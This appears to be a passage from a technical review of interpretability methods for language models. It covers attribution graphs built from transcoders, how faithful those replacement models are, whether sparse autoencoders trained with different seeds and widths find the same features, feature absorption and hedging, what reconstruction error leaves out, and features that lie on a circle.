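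A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Dropping nodes with little influence on the output typically removes nine-tenths of them and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained.

People then group the remaining latents by hand into "supernodes". In one test prompt, the model has to give the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group", and three latents respond to "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the three become one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic methods, but none could produce all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this labour. When people do the grouping, their expectations can influence which explanation the graph seems to support.

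Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is the share of input to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. In a chain of five steps where errors supply 10% of the input at each step, completeness is 0.9 but the replacement score is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

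In the last stage, researchers test the graph by changing a group of latents in the original model and checking whether later latents and the output respond as the edges predict. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, added 36 and 59, the graph had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the latents for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the approximate size but added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing those for a final 9 gave 91, but the same reasoning, with 6 plus 6, predicts 92.

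Such tests support the main paths but don't confirm the details. Ameisen and colleagues usually edited whole supernodes, tried several ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect. They also kept the attention patterns fixed during the edits, so the tests couldn't detect effects caused by changes in attention. Across many pairs of latents, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much ablating the earlier latent changed the later one.

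### Traces on open-weight models

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the method for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. This version uses Gemma Scope's transcoders for Gemma. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library, which now also supports Qwen3 4B. In an overview of such work by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues at several laboratories, Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen give the example of a two-step question, for which a graph can show a model going from Dallas to Texas and then to the state's capital, Austin. They call such a graph an execution trace, because it covers a single prompt and doesn't directly show how the model stores facts in general.

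*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports a trace on Gemma 2 2B with more detailed tests. It studies how the model continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell" in the MIT License, a standard software licence that the model has memorised. With single-layer transcoders, the graph has two main groups of latents in late layers. One promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling", and the other promotes present-tense verbs of any kind. Together they make "sell" almost certain.

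The verb latents also fired outside the licence, on 11 of 20 new prompts that listed present-tense verbs and on none of 20 controls. Pushing them moderately in the negative direction made Gemma write "selling" instead of "sell". The same edit also shifted predictions from the present tense to forms like "publishing" in a licence the researchers had made up. This is good evidence that general grammar contributes to the memorised line, but the latents missed nine of the 20 suitable prompts, which suggests that their label is too broad.

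The effect is larger for arithmetic. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found latents in three public transcoders that match these neurons. Ablating the latents' contributions cut the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. The latents are clearly part of the computation, but since each one closely copies a neuron, researchers could find the same units without a dictionary.

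Transcoders can also miss the overall structure of a computation. Lindsey and colleagues point to evidence that models represent numbers on a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry. Graphs of addition contain latents for particular combinations of inputs, like entries in a lookup table, and don't show the helix.

### Cross-layer and single-layer graphs

Cross-layer transcoders do better than single-layer transcoders on the usual measures. McDougall and colleagues found that they give sparser graphs for Gemma 3, needing fewer latents to account for a given share of the influence on the output. Their published curve is for one prompt, "The National Data Authority (N", on the chat version of Gemma 3 1B. Lindsey and colleagues report the same advantage on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, even with equal numbers of parameters, but say single-layer transcoders aren't dramatically worse.

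Results for skip connections are less consistent. McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections reduced reconstruction error and concentrated influence in fewer latents. Lindsey and colleagues also found lower reconstruction error, but replacement scores for GPT-2 generally got slightly worse. They suspect that skip connections carry errors forward from earlier layers, which helps reconstruct the activations without explaining them.

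A shorter graph is an advantage only if the model's own computation is equally short. Lange and colleagues built a tiny network by hand to show how a cross-layer transcoder can skip a real step. The network computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Its first layer works out the two XORs with four neurons, such as ReLU(a − b − 1). Its second layer has one neuron, which adds those four results and subtracts 1, so it is positive only when both XORs are true. The cross-layer transcoder rebuilt the outputs of both layers perfectly using eight latents, all in the first layer. Four of them each recognised one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true and wrote the final answer directly. In the resulting circuit, the second layer does nothing with the intermediate results, yet the real network fails if one cuts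 the link between its layers. Single-layer transcoders kept both steps.

The training loss encourages this shortcut. A penalty on the number of active latents doesn't increase when an active latent writes to more layers. Penalties that also depend on the lengths of a latent's output directions usually treat those directions as one long vector, so nine directions of length 1 have a combined length of √9 = 3, whereas nine separate latents with one such direction each would have a total of 9.

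A lookup table for 16 possible inputs needs few entries, but lookup tables may be impractical for most of what a language model does. Lange and colleagues still found signs of the same tendency in real models. On GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while single-layer transcoders trained the same way showed no such pattern. On Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the attribution in cross-layer graphs came from layers 0 and 1, whereas all layers contributed about equally in single-layer graphs. The Gemma comparison is weaker evidence because different teams trained the two sets of transcoders.

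The cross-layer graph for the MIT License had no counterpart to the verb latents. Its "sell" latents connected mainly to early latents for particular tokens, which suggested pure memorisation. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the true circuit in Gemma is unknown, so the cross-layer graph could be correct. But the verb latents also changed the output on unfamiliar text, which a circuit made only of memorised tokens doesn't explain.

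### How faithful are the replacements?

Papers from 2026 report high scores for replacement models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compares replacement models for four models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On the paper's own task prompts, the replacement for the smallest model had the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time. The paper concludes that a poor transcoder can't explain why certain circuits didn't appear in that model. This conclusion is too strong, because the XOR transcoder matched its network perfectly and still lacked half the circuit.

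Making a replacement model match the original model's output more closely can make the graph worse. Lindsey and colleagues trained GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) tests the replacement and completeness scores by changing a model without changing its transcoder. In each of 20 trials, the researchers edited the model's weights to alter one fact, then traced prompts about that fact and about related, unedited ones. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score dropped by about 0.3, but completeness dropped by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on the unedited facts. Completeness dropped less because the error nodes absorbed most of what the old transcoder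 could no longer account for, so a completeness of 0.95 is weak evidence that a graph is right.

A more direct check compares how the replacement and the original respond to small changes in their input. An example in the Transformer Circuits Thread shows how the two can differ. Suppose a block outputs the absolute value of each of two numbers, and the input (1, 1) is very common. A transcoder can save a latent by treating this input as a single pattern, with input direction (0.5, 0.5) and output direction (1, 1). The latent gives the correct output for (1, 1), but it also outputs (1, 1) for the input (1.2, 0.8), where the real block outputs (1.2, 0.8).

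The Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, captures this difference. Near (1, 1), the real block's Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the latent's has 0.5 in all four entries. The cosine similarity between the two matrices, each treated as a list of four numbers, is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

Shabalin and Piotrowski made this comparison for Gemma 3 4B with Gemma Scope 2 transcoders and found a similarity of only about 0.3. Latents that closely matched a single neuron scored about the same on their own, while all the other latents together scored about 0.05. So even where the transcoder's output is close to the block's, most of its latents seem to capture little of how the block responds to a small change. The test covers only very small changes in base models, though, and larger interventions might give a different result.

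They also looked at two public cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 across layers and models. They regard this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer links don't reflect the model's computation, which fits the shortcut that Lange and colleagues describe.

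Ameisen and colleagues made larger edits to Anthropic's own models and to replacement models that included error nodes, then compared the effects. One layer after the edit, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Links between nearby layers are therefore more trustworthy than a long path from the prompt to the answer.

### What the graphs leave out

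Because researchers hold attention fixed, a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it does not show that the model attended to the earlier word because it followed "Aunt", which is the important step. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a latent that fires after the correct option, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

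Researchers have started to fill this gap. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced a version of circuit tracing with attention on Neuronpedia (*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*).

Error nodes leave a different kind of gap. They feed into later latents but have no inputs of their own, so any path traced backward to one ends there. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they couldn't trace where the model's refusal came from. Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes block the important paths in many graphs.

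Standard graphs also omit inactive latents, even when their inactivity matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for known names suppress others that lead the model to say it can't answer. Explaining an invented answer would require knowing why the "can't answer" latents didn't fire, but a graph of that prompt wouldn't include them. Researchers can add them by hand, usually after comparing the prompt with a similar one on which they fire, but only if they already suspect something is missing.

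## Do two dictionaries trained on the same model find the same features?

Single-layer and cross-layer transcoders can produce different circuits for the same prediction, perhaps because they have different training objectives. But even two SAEs of the same design, trained on the same activations, contain partly different latents, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each recovers a fixed list of features from the model. How much they differ depends on the SAEs' type, width and L0, and researchers dispute whether a single right list exists.

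### Changing only the random seed

A number called the seed determines an SAE's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the seed. Latents come in no particular order, so they first paired the latents of different SAEs. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

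By this rule, two dictionaries with 131,000 latents for a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their latents, and two with 32,000 latents for Pythia 160M shared 42%. When nine dictionaries were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no partner in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865, but its assigned partner in another run had a similarity of 0.10. A single run therefore misses some latents that people would find meaningful.

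Overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose widened the dictionary or let more latents fire, and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs that penalise how strongly latents fire than for TopK SAEs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured overlap in more detail by training 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary, they calculated the fraction of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They called a latent unstable if this fraction was 5% or less and stable if it was 95% or more. The table compares several types of SAE with 16,384 latents each.

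| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with strength penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK trained at several sparsity levels | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The most repeatable type is also the worst at reconstruction, so choosing an SAE for its stability has a price.

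Dictionaries trained on Gemma agreed with each other more than those trained on Llama. In TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 56.3% of latents were stable and only 1.3% were unstable. The two results are not directly comparable, because the Llama dictionaries were eight times as wide and came from a feed-forward block instead of the residual stream, and Paulo and Belrose's rule also required the encoders to match. At a width of 65,536, the stable share for Gemma fell to 48.2%, but the number of stable latents rose from about 9,200 to about 31,600.

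The published Gemma Scope dictionaries can't be used to check this. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, so agreement between two of them may partly reflect their common starting point.

### What the unstable latents do

Unstable latents matter less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of latents from the GPT-2 reconstructions, taking out four times as many unstable latents as stable ones because the unstable ones are less active. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and next-token prediction. Automatic labels for unstable latents also tended to describe spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

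The unstable latents' directions, taken together, lie mostly in a smaller part of the activation space, and largely the same part in every run, so these latents aren't just noise. Suppose the model's activity in some plane is spread evenly in all directions. An SAE could cover the plane with three directions 120° apart, like the triangle in the earlier example. A second run could learn the same triangle turned by 60°. Each of its directions would then have a similarity of only 0.5 to the nearest one in the first run, so no latent would count as shared, even though both dictionaries cover the plane equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this kind of ambiguity in artificial data, but they don't claim it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

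In one study, more training reduced the share of unstable latents in GPT-2 dictionaries only up to about 10 billion tokens, after which it levelled off at about 8%. The study had more success pooling latents from several runs. It removed near-duplicates, kept the latents that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary, which explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable latents.

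A dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately before its features have settled. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with one trained on 500 million. The smaller dictionaries' training sets were enough to bring reconstruction close to the full-data level, but under Paulo and Belrose's matching rule, only 2%, 17% and 29% of latents, respectively, matched the full-data dictionary. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compared TopK dictionaries from different seeds for a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, while agreement between the dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 passes.

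### Wider dictionaries

Widening a dictionary changes its latents as well as adding new ones. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a wider dictionary, it split into three latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Researchers call this feature splitting. It isn't necessarily an error, because a broad latent and narrower ones can all be accurate.

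In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any width gives a dictionary that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. To test completeness, they inserted latents from a wide SAE into a narrower one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the narrow SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the narrow SAE already had that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so the new latent should replace an old one.

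In a comparison of GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the wider dictionary had no close match in the narrower one. Inserting such latents into the narrower one cut its squared error by almost 10%. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". When it is active, the narrow dictionary's error rises by 0.589 and the wide one's by only 0.293. The same procedure worked on Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,000 and 32,000 latents, with a similarity threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.7 for separating new latents from old ones. Narrow dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and their errors don't come only from merging fine distinctions.

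To test whether latents are indivisible, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" represented each of 49,152 GPT-2 latents as a combination of about four parts from a list of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

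The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size, which supports the earlier worry about false compounds such as "blue square". But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. A sensible breakdown also doesn't show that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from these parts, since related concepts could have similar directions for other reasons.

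### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Feature absorption is a more serious fault than splitting because it makes a latent's label wrong in places that are hard to predict. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it in *A is for Absorption* with a spelling task. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few words, each followed by its first letter, then a new word, and read the residual stream at that new word. The correct first letter is always known, and the SAE can be compared with a linear probe.

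In a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. It fires on most of them but not on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear probe for the first letter classifies it correctly. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", is active instead. Its direction has only about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity to the probe, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Ablating latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling of "short". The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent before ablating it, so the model was still using first-letter information, which came from latent 1085 rather than latent 6510.

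The training loss favours this arrangement. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the rest of what is specific to "short", each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. The activation on "short" is s + w, and a dictionary can reconstruct it in two ways:

separate latents: 1·s + 1·w, with two latents active

absorption: 1·(s + w), with one latent active

Both dictionaries reconstruct "short" exactly, and both use s alone on other S words. A penalty of λ for each active latent therefore adds 2λ to the loss on "short" with separate latents and λ with absorption. A penalty on strength multiplied by length is also lower with absorption, because s + w has a length of √2, or about 1.41, while the separate directions have a total length of 2. In Chanin and colleagues' toy version, the general feature is present on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, always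 together with the general one. Absorption reduces the average number of active latents from 0.30 to 0.25 without making reconstruction worse. More data wouldn't correct this, because the absorbing dictionary has the lower loss.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They used the same task to detect splitting, by checking whether a second latent clearly improves first-letter predictions. *Tree SAE* (2026) sets the threshold at a rise of 0.03 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. One Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 0, for example, has separate latents for lowercase and uppercase L. That split does little harm because both latents are easy to find. Absorption is harder to spot, because people wouldn't expect a latent for "short" to also carry the information that the word starts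 with S.

### Too few latents, or too few active

Absorption requires a dictionary with room for both latents. A dictionary that is too narrow has a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso named feature hedging in 2025. Suppose that some activations contain a "food" direction of length 1, and that half of these also contain a "fruit" direction of length 1 at right angles to it. If the dictionary has only one latent for both, pointing it exactly at "food" leaves an average squared error of 0.5. Turning it 32° toward "fruit" reduces the error to 0.19. The reconstruction term alone produces this mixture, so weakening the sparsity penalty won't remove it.

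An L0 that is too low can mix features even when the dictionary is wide enough. For example, suppose two unrelated features have the same strength and are each present on half of all tokens, and a TopK dictionary has two latents but lets only one fire at a time. If each latent matches one feature, the dictionary misses a feature whenever both are present, for an average error of 0.25. Turning one latent 32° toward the other cuts the error to about 0.10. If both latents could fire, the dictionary that matches each latent to one feature would have no error. A wrong choice of K can therefore create a compound latent even when the features occur independently in text.

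On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents missed many words they should have fired on when the dictionary's L0 was low, and fired on too many others when it was high. No dictionary matched the linear probe, but the best results came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, though the best value varied by letter.

### When a shovel turns yellow

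Even within a single dictionary, the set of active latents can change in ways that its labels wouldn't lead anyone to expect. If latents behaved like a list of properties, "yellow shovel" should activate the latents for "shovel" plus some for "yellow". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this on Gemma 3 with 200 nouns, adding up to five adjectives to each. They always read the latents at the noun and calculated

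lost-latent rate = (latents active for the noun alone but not with adjectives) / (latents active for the noun alone)

Adding adjectives to a noun typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the latents active on it, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. If 50 latents are active on "shovel", that means 10 to 30 of them switch off.

Bolik and colleagues looked for the lost latents by applying the same dictionary to earlier layers. About 60% of those missing in the middle of the model had been active earlier, usually on the noun itself. Where they went missing, around 80% of these had readings near zero, so most had faded rather than being strongly suppressed. Absorption might explain some of the losses, but Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce it, showed similar trends.

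Some of the change may be legitimate, since an adjective can alter what the model predicts next, and the activation at the noun should reflect that. The losses are still a problem for anyone who uses overlap between sets of latents to measure similarity of meaning. In a separate test on Gemma 3 270M, this overlap was essentially unrelated to people's judgements of how typical an item is of its category, such as whether a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. It also grouped items into categories no better than the raw activations did.

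### Changing the loss

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, attack absorption through the training objective. The loss adds up reconstruction errors for nested portions of the dictionary:

loss = Σ ‖x − x̂(first m latents)‖² + sparsity penalty, summed over several values of m

In Ghosh and colleagues' version, the portions contain the first 512, 1,536, 3,584 and 7,680 latents, and then all 16,384. General latents tend to end up in the early portions because those have to reconstruct every activation without the later latents.

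Suppose "starts with S" is in the first portion and "short" is in a later one. On the word "short", the first portion must reconstruct s + w by itself. If the S latent fires, only w is missing and the squared error is 1. If absorption stops the S latent from firing, the error is 2. Absorption still subtracts λ from the loss, but it now also adds 1, so it lowers the loss only if λ is greater than 1. This added error doesn't discourage absorption between two latents that first enter in the same portion. The first portion is also a narrow dictionary, which encourages hedging.

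In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than other designs but did substantially better on tests of whether latents keep concepts apart, including tests for absorption. The design reduces absorption but does not remove other errors, such as the loss of sensitivity in wider dictionaries.

### Different resolutions, or one list of atoms?

Leask and colleagues accept that dictionaries differ and recommend trying several widths for each task. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard a dictionary as one useful way to divide the activation space into categories, which can be divided further. On this view, an SAE with one latent for L and an SAE with two describe the same activations at different resolutions. This fits splitting well but not absorption, because a detector for S that misses "short" is wrong at any resolution.

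Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there is a single underlying list of directions, which they call atoms, and that dictionaries recover it piece by piece. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K atoms and that the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that the list is then unique in a strong sense. No other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer active latents, and any smaller dictionary that describes them exactly must sometimes use at least 2K active latents.

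Their second result concerns dictionaries that are too small for the whole list. If pᵢ is the fraction of inputs on which atom i is present, and T(m) is the sum of these fractions for all atoms beyond the m most common, a good dictionary with m latents recovers every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. Common atoms therefore come first, and a wider dictionary should keep them while adding rarer ones. Two dictionaries trained on different text should share the atoms that are common in both.

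Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal components, a standard alternative to SAEs, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15%.

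The theory also predicts that a general latent lost through splitting will return in a wide enough dictionary. In one of the embedding models, a dictionary with 512 latents had a latent for texts starting with "a" that detected 96% of those starting with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent detected only 24% of them, and a new "ab" latent detected 87%. In much wider dictionaries, detection of "a" improved again. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let as many latents fire in the small dictionaries as in the largest ones, which suggests that the L0 had been too low.

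This seems to contradict Chanin and colleagues, who concluded that changing the width or sparsity would not eliminate absorption, but the two theories make different assumptions about feature strength. In the example with "short", both features have strength 1, so the S latent can stay inactive without making the reconstruction worse. Peng and colleagues assume that a specific feature can be stronger than the general one it implies. If w had strength 2 and s still had strength 1, the absorbing latent would return 2s + 2w, and the S latent would need a strength of −1 to correct it, which an SAE doesn't allow. Their theory also sets a maximum number of active latents but doesn't penalize using all of them, so absorption has no advantage if the maximum is high enough. It is not yet known whether per-token activations in a model like Gemma meet these conditions.

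The results across seeds partly fit the theory, since stable latents in GPT-2 fire more than twice as often as unstable ones. But the theory describes dictionaries with close to the lowest possible loss, and training can get stuck before it reaches one. A high rate of matching could also come from biases that all SAEs share, so it doesn't prove that the shared directions are atoms.

### What instability implies about internal variables

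When two SAEs trained on the same model disagree, either the loss has several good solutions or training failed to find the best one. The disagreement can't show that the model lacks definite internal variables, because its weights are the same for both SAEs. In the rotated triangles example, the variable might be a position in the plane, which both dictionaries preserve but neither represents with a single latent.

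Disagreement between dictionaries rules out some inferences from a single one. If a dictionary has no latent for a concept, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because another seed or width might have found it. If a latent fails to fire on a text, that is weak evidence that the concept is missing from the text, as in the case of the word "short". A latent that appears in only one run needs support from outside the dictionary before anyone treats it as something the model computes.

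Reappearing across seeds doesn't show that a latent represents the model accurately either. Training favours folding "starts with S" into "short" in every run, so the resulting latents could appear under every seed and still misrepresent how the model stores spelling. Repeating the training helps filter out accidents of initialisation, but Gemma Scope users would have to train new dictionaries, and a short rerun on 50 million tokens wouldn't be enough.

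## What do dictionaries leave out?

The reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, is the part of an activation that an SAE fails to rebuild. Researchers can't trace a circuit back through it, and a probe that reads only the reconstruction can't use it. Some of the error comes from concepts that a wider dictionary would contain, but some doesn't shrink as dictionaries grow. Other information is preserved in the reconstruction but is hard to recognise because the model represents it as a position on a circle or curve rather than as a single direction.

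### Why a small error can be costly

In Gemma Scope 2, as in the first collection, McDougall and colleagues found that a similar fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) came with a larger rise in the model's loss in the residual stream than at the other sites. The rise in loss can also differ within one site for the same FVU, because FVU weights all variance equally, while later layers may depend heavily on a direction that varies little. Suppose 99% of the variance in an activation concerns the topic of a text, and 1% records whether the subject is singular or plural. A dictionary that drops only the second part has an FVU of 0.01. But if the next word is either "is" or "are", a model that gave the correct word a probability close to 1 now gives each word about 0.5, and the loss on that token rises by about ln 2, or 0.69. A dictionary could also drop a quarter of the variance without raising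 the loss, if later layers didn't use that quarter.

An older Gemma Scope dictionary, with 16,384 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, looks good or bad depending on the measure. According to Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page, it explains 75% of the variance, and its reconstructions raise the model's loss from 2.94 to 3.05. The page also gives it a score of 0.99 for preserving performance, but that score compares the rise with the loss of 12.44 that results from ablating the activation, which is so high that almost any reconstruction would score well. The rise of 0.11 still lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 10%.

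*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one site in Gemma 3 1B on three simple language tasks, to see how well the combined effects of individual latents account for the model's behaviour. Better reconstruction did not mean fewer sign errors in these accounts. The correlation between the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and the rate of sign errors was between −0.11 and −0.01.

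The direction of the error matters as well as its size. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that SAE errors raise the loss more than random changes of the same length. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) point out in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that later work found no such gap when the random changes ran along the difference between two real activations. SAE errors may therefore be harmful mainly because they lie along directions the model uses.

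### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues asked how much of the error a simple formula could predict. They ran Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 300 texts, rebuilt the activations with Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries, and fitted the matrix B and constant c that best satisfy

e ≈ Bx + c

They fitted the formula on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. A concept with no latent produces this kind of error. If its direction d has length 1 and is at right angles to every direction in the dictionary, the error is (d · x)d, which is linear in x.

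The formula predicted about half of the error, with a range of 15% to 72% across dictionaries. The error's size was easier to predict, and a single weighted sum of the activation's entries typically explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. Wide dictionaries did badly on mostly the same tokens as narrow ones. The reconstructions were about 10% too short, but this can't fully explain why the error was predictable, because the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation.

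Wider dictionaries had less error, but in the middle layers of both Gemma models the improvement came from the linearly predictable part of the error. At a fixed L0, the rest of the error stayed at about the same share of the activation's variance as dictionaries got wider. Letting more latents fire reduced it, and in some other layers it also fell a little with width.

Engels and colleagues infer that this remainder probably doesn't consist of concepts that still lack a latent, and that widening dictionaries may not be the best way to explain more of a model. To check, they trained new SAEs on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B dictionary. The SAE trained on the remainder did modestly worse, with an FVU of 0.59 compared with 0.54 for the predictable part, and labels that scored about five points lower. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the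 remainder isn't harmless noise.

Even when an activation is a sum of ordinary features, an SAE can make an error that no linear formula predicts. In the earlier example with three directions 120° apart, the SAE rebuilds each direction perfectly on its own but returns only half of d₁ + d₂. A linear formula that gives zero error for d₁, d₂ and d₃ gives zero everywhere in the plane, so it misses this error. Engels and colleagues tested for encoder mistakes by replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best latents. Total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, but the part that no linear formula predicts barely changed, so a weak encoder is probably not its main cause.

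They also suggested giving SAEs a separate channel for the few directions that are active nearly all the time. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a similar idea. A few tokens have far larger activations than the rest, mainly along one direction, and reconstructing them takes up latents that could otherwise describe content. The researchers removed that direction before training and added it back afterwards. FVU on the remaining content fell in every model, by 0.8% to 33.9%. In Gemma 2 2B and two older models, 68% to 80% of the gain remained when the researchers gave the SAE one fewer latent to offset the extra number needed to add the direction back.

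Another possibility is that the error holds information about combinations of concepts, since "surprise" means something different next to "birthday" than next to "diagnosis". In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) tried to predict the error in OpenLLaMA 3B from an SAE's latents, using a linear term and a term for pairs of latents. The two terms together cut the error by 23%, but the linear term supplied 95.5% of the correction. An ordinary SAE could get the linear term's benefit by adjusting its decoder, so the result is weak evidence that combinations make up much of the error.

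### Days of the week on a circle

The linear representation hypothesis, in its usual form, holds that models represent each concept as one direction with a strength. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) argues that some features need at least two dimensions. The paper calls a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. A feature whose values lie on a circle is irreducible because its coordinates constrain each other. If one is 0, the other must be at its highest or lowest value.

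To find such features, they grouped latents with similar decoder directions, rebuilt the activations using only one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2, three of these plots showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each arranged in order around a circle. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. For Llama 3 8B, they found the circles without a dictionary, by plotting the activations along the directions in which they varied most.

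They then tested whether the models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. If the days are numbered from a = 0 to 6, their positions on the circle are

circle(a) = (cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7))

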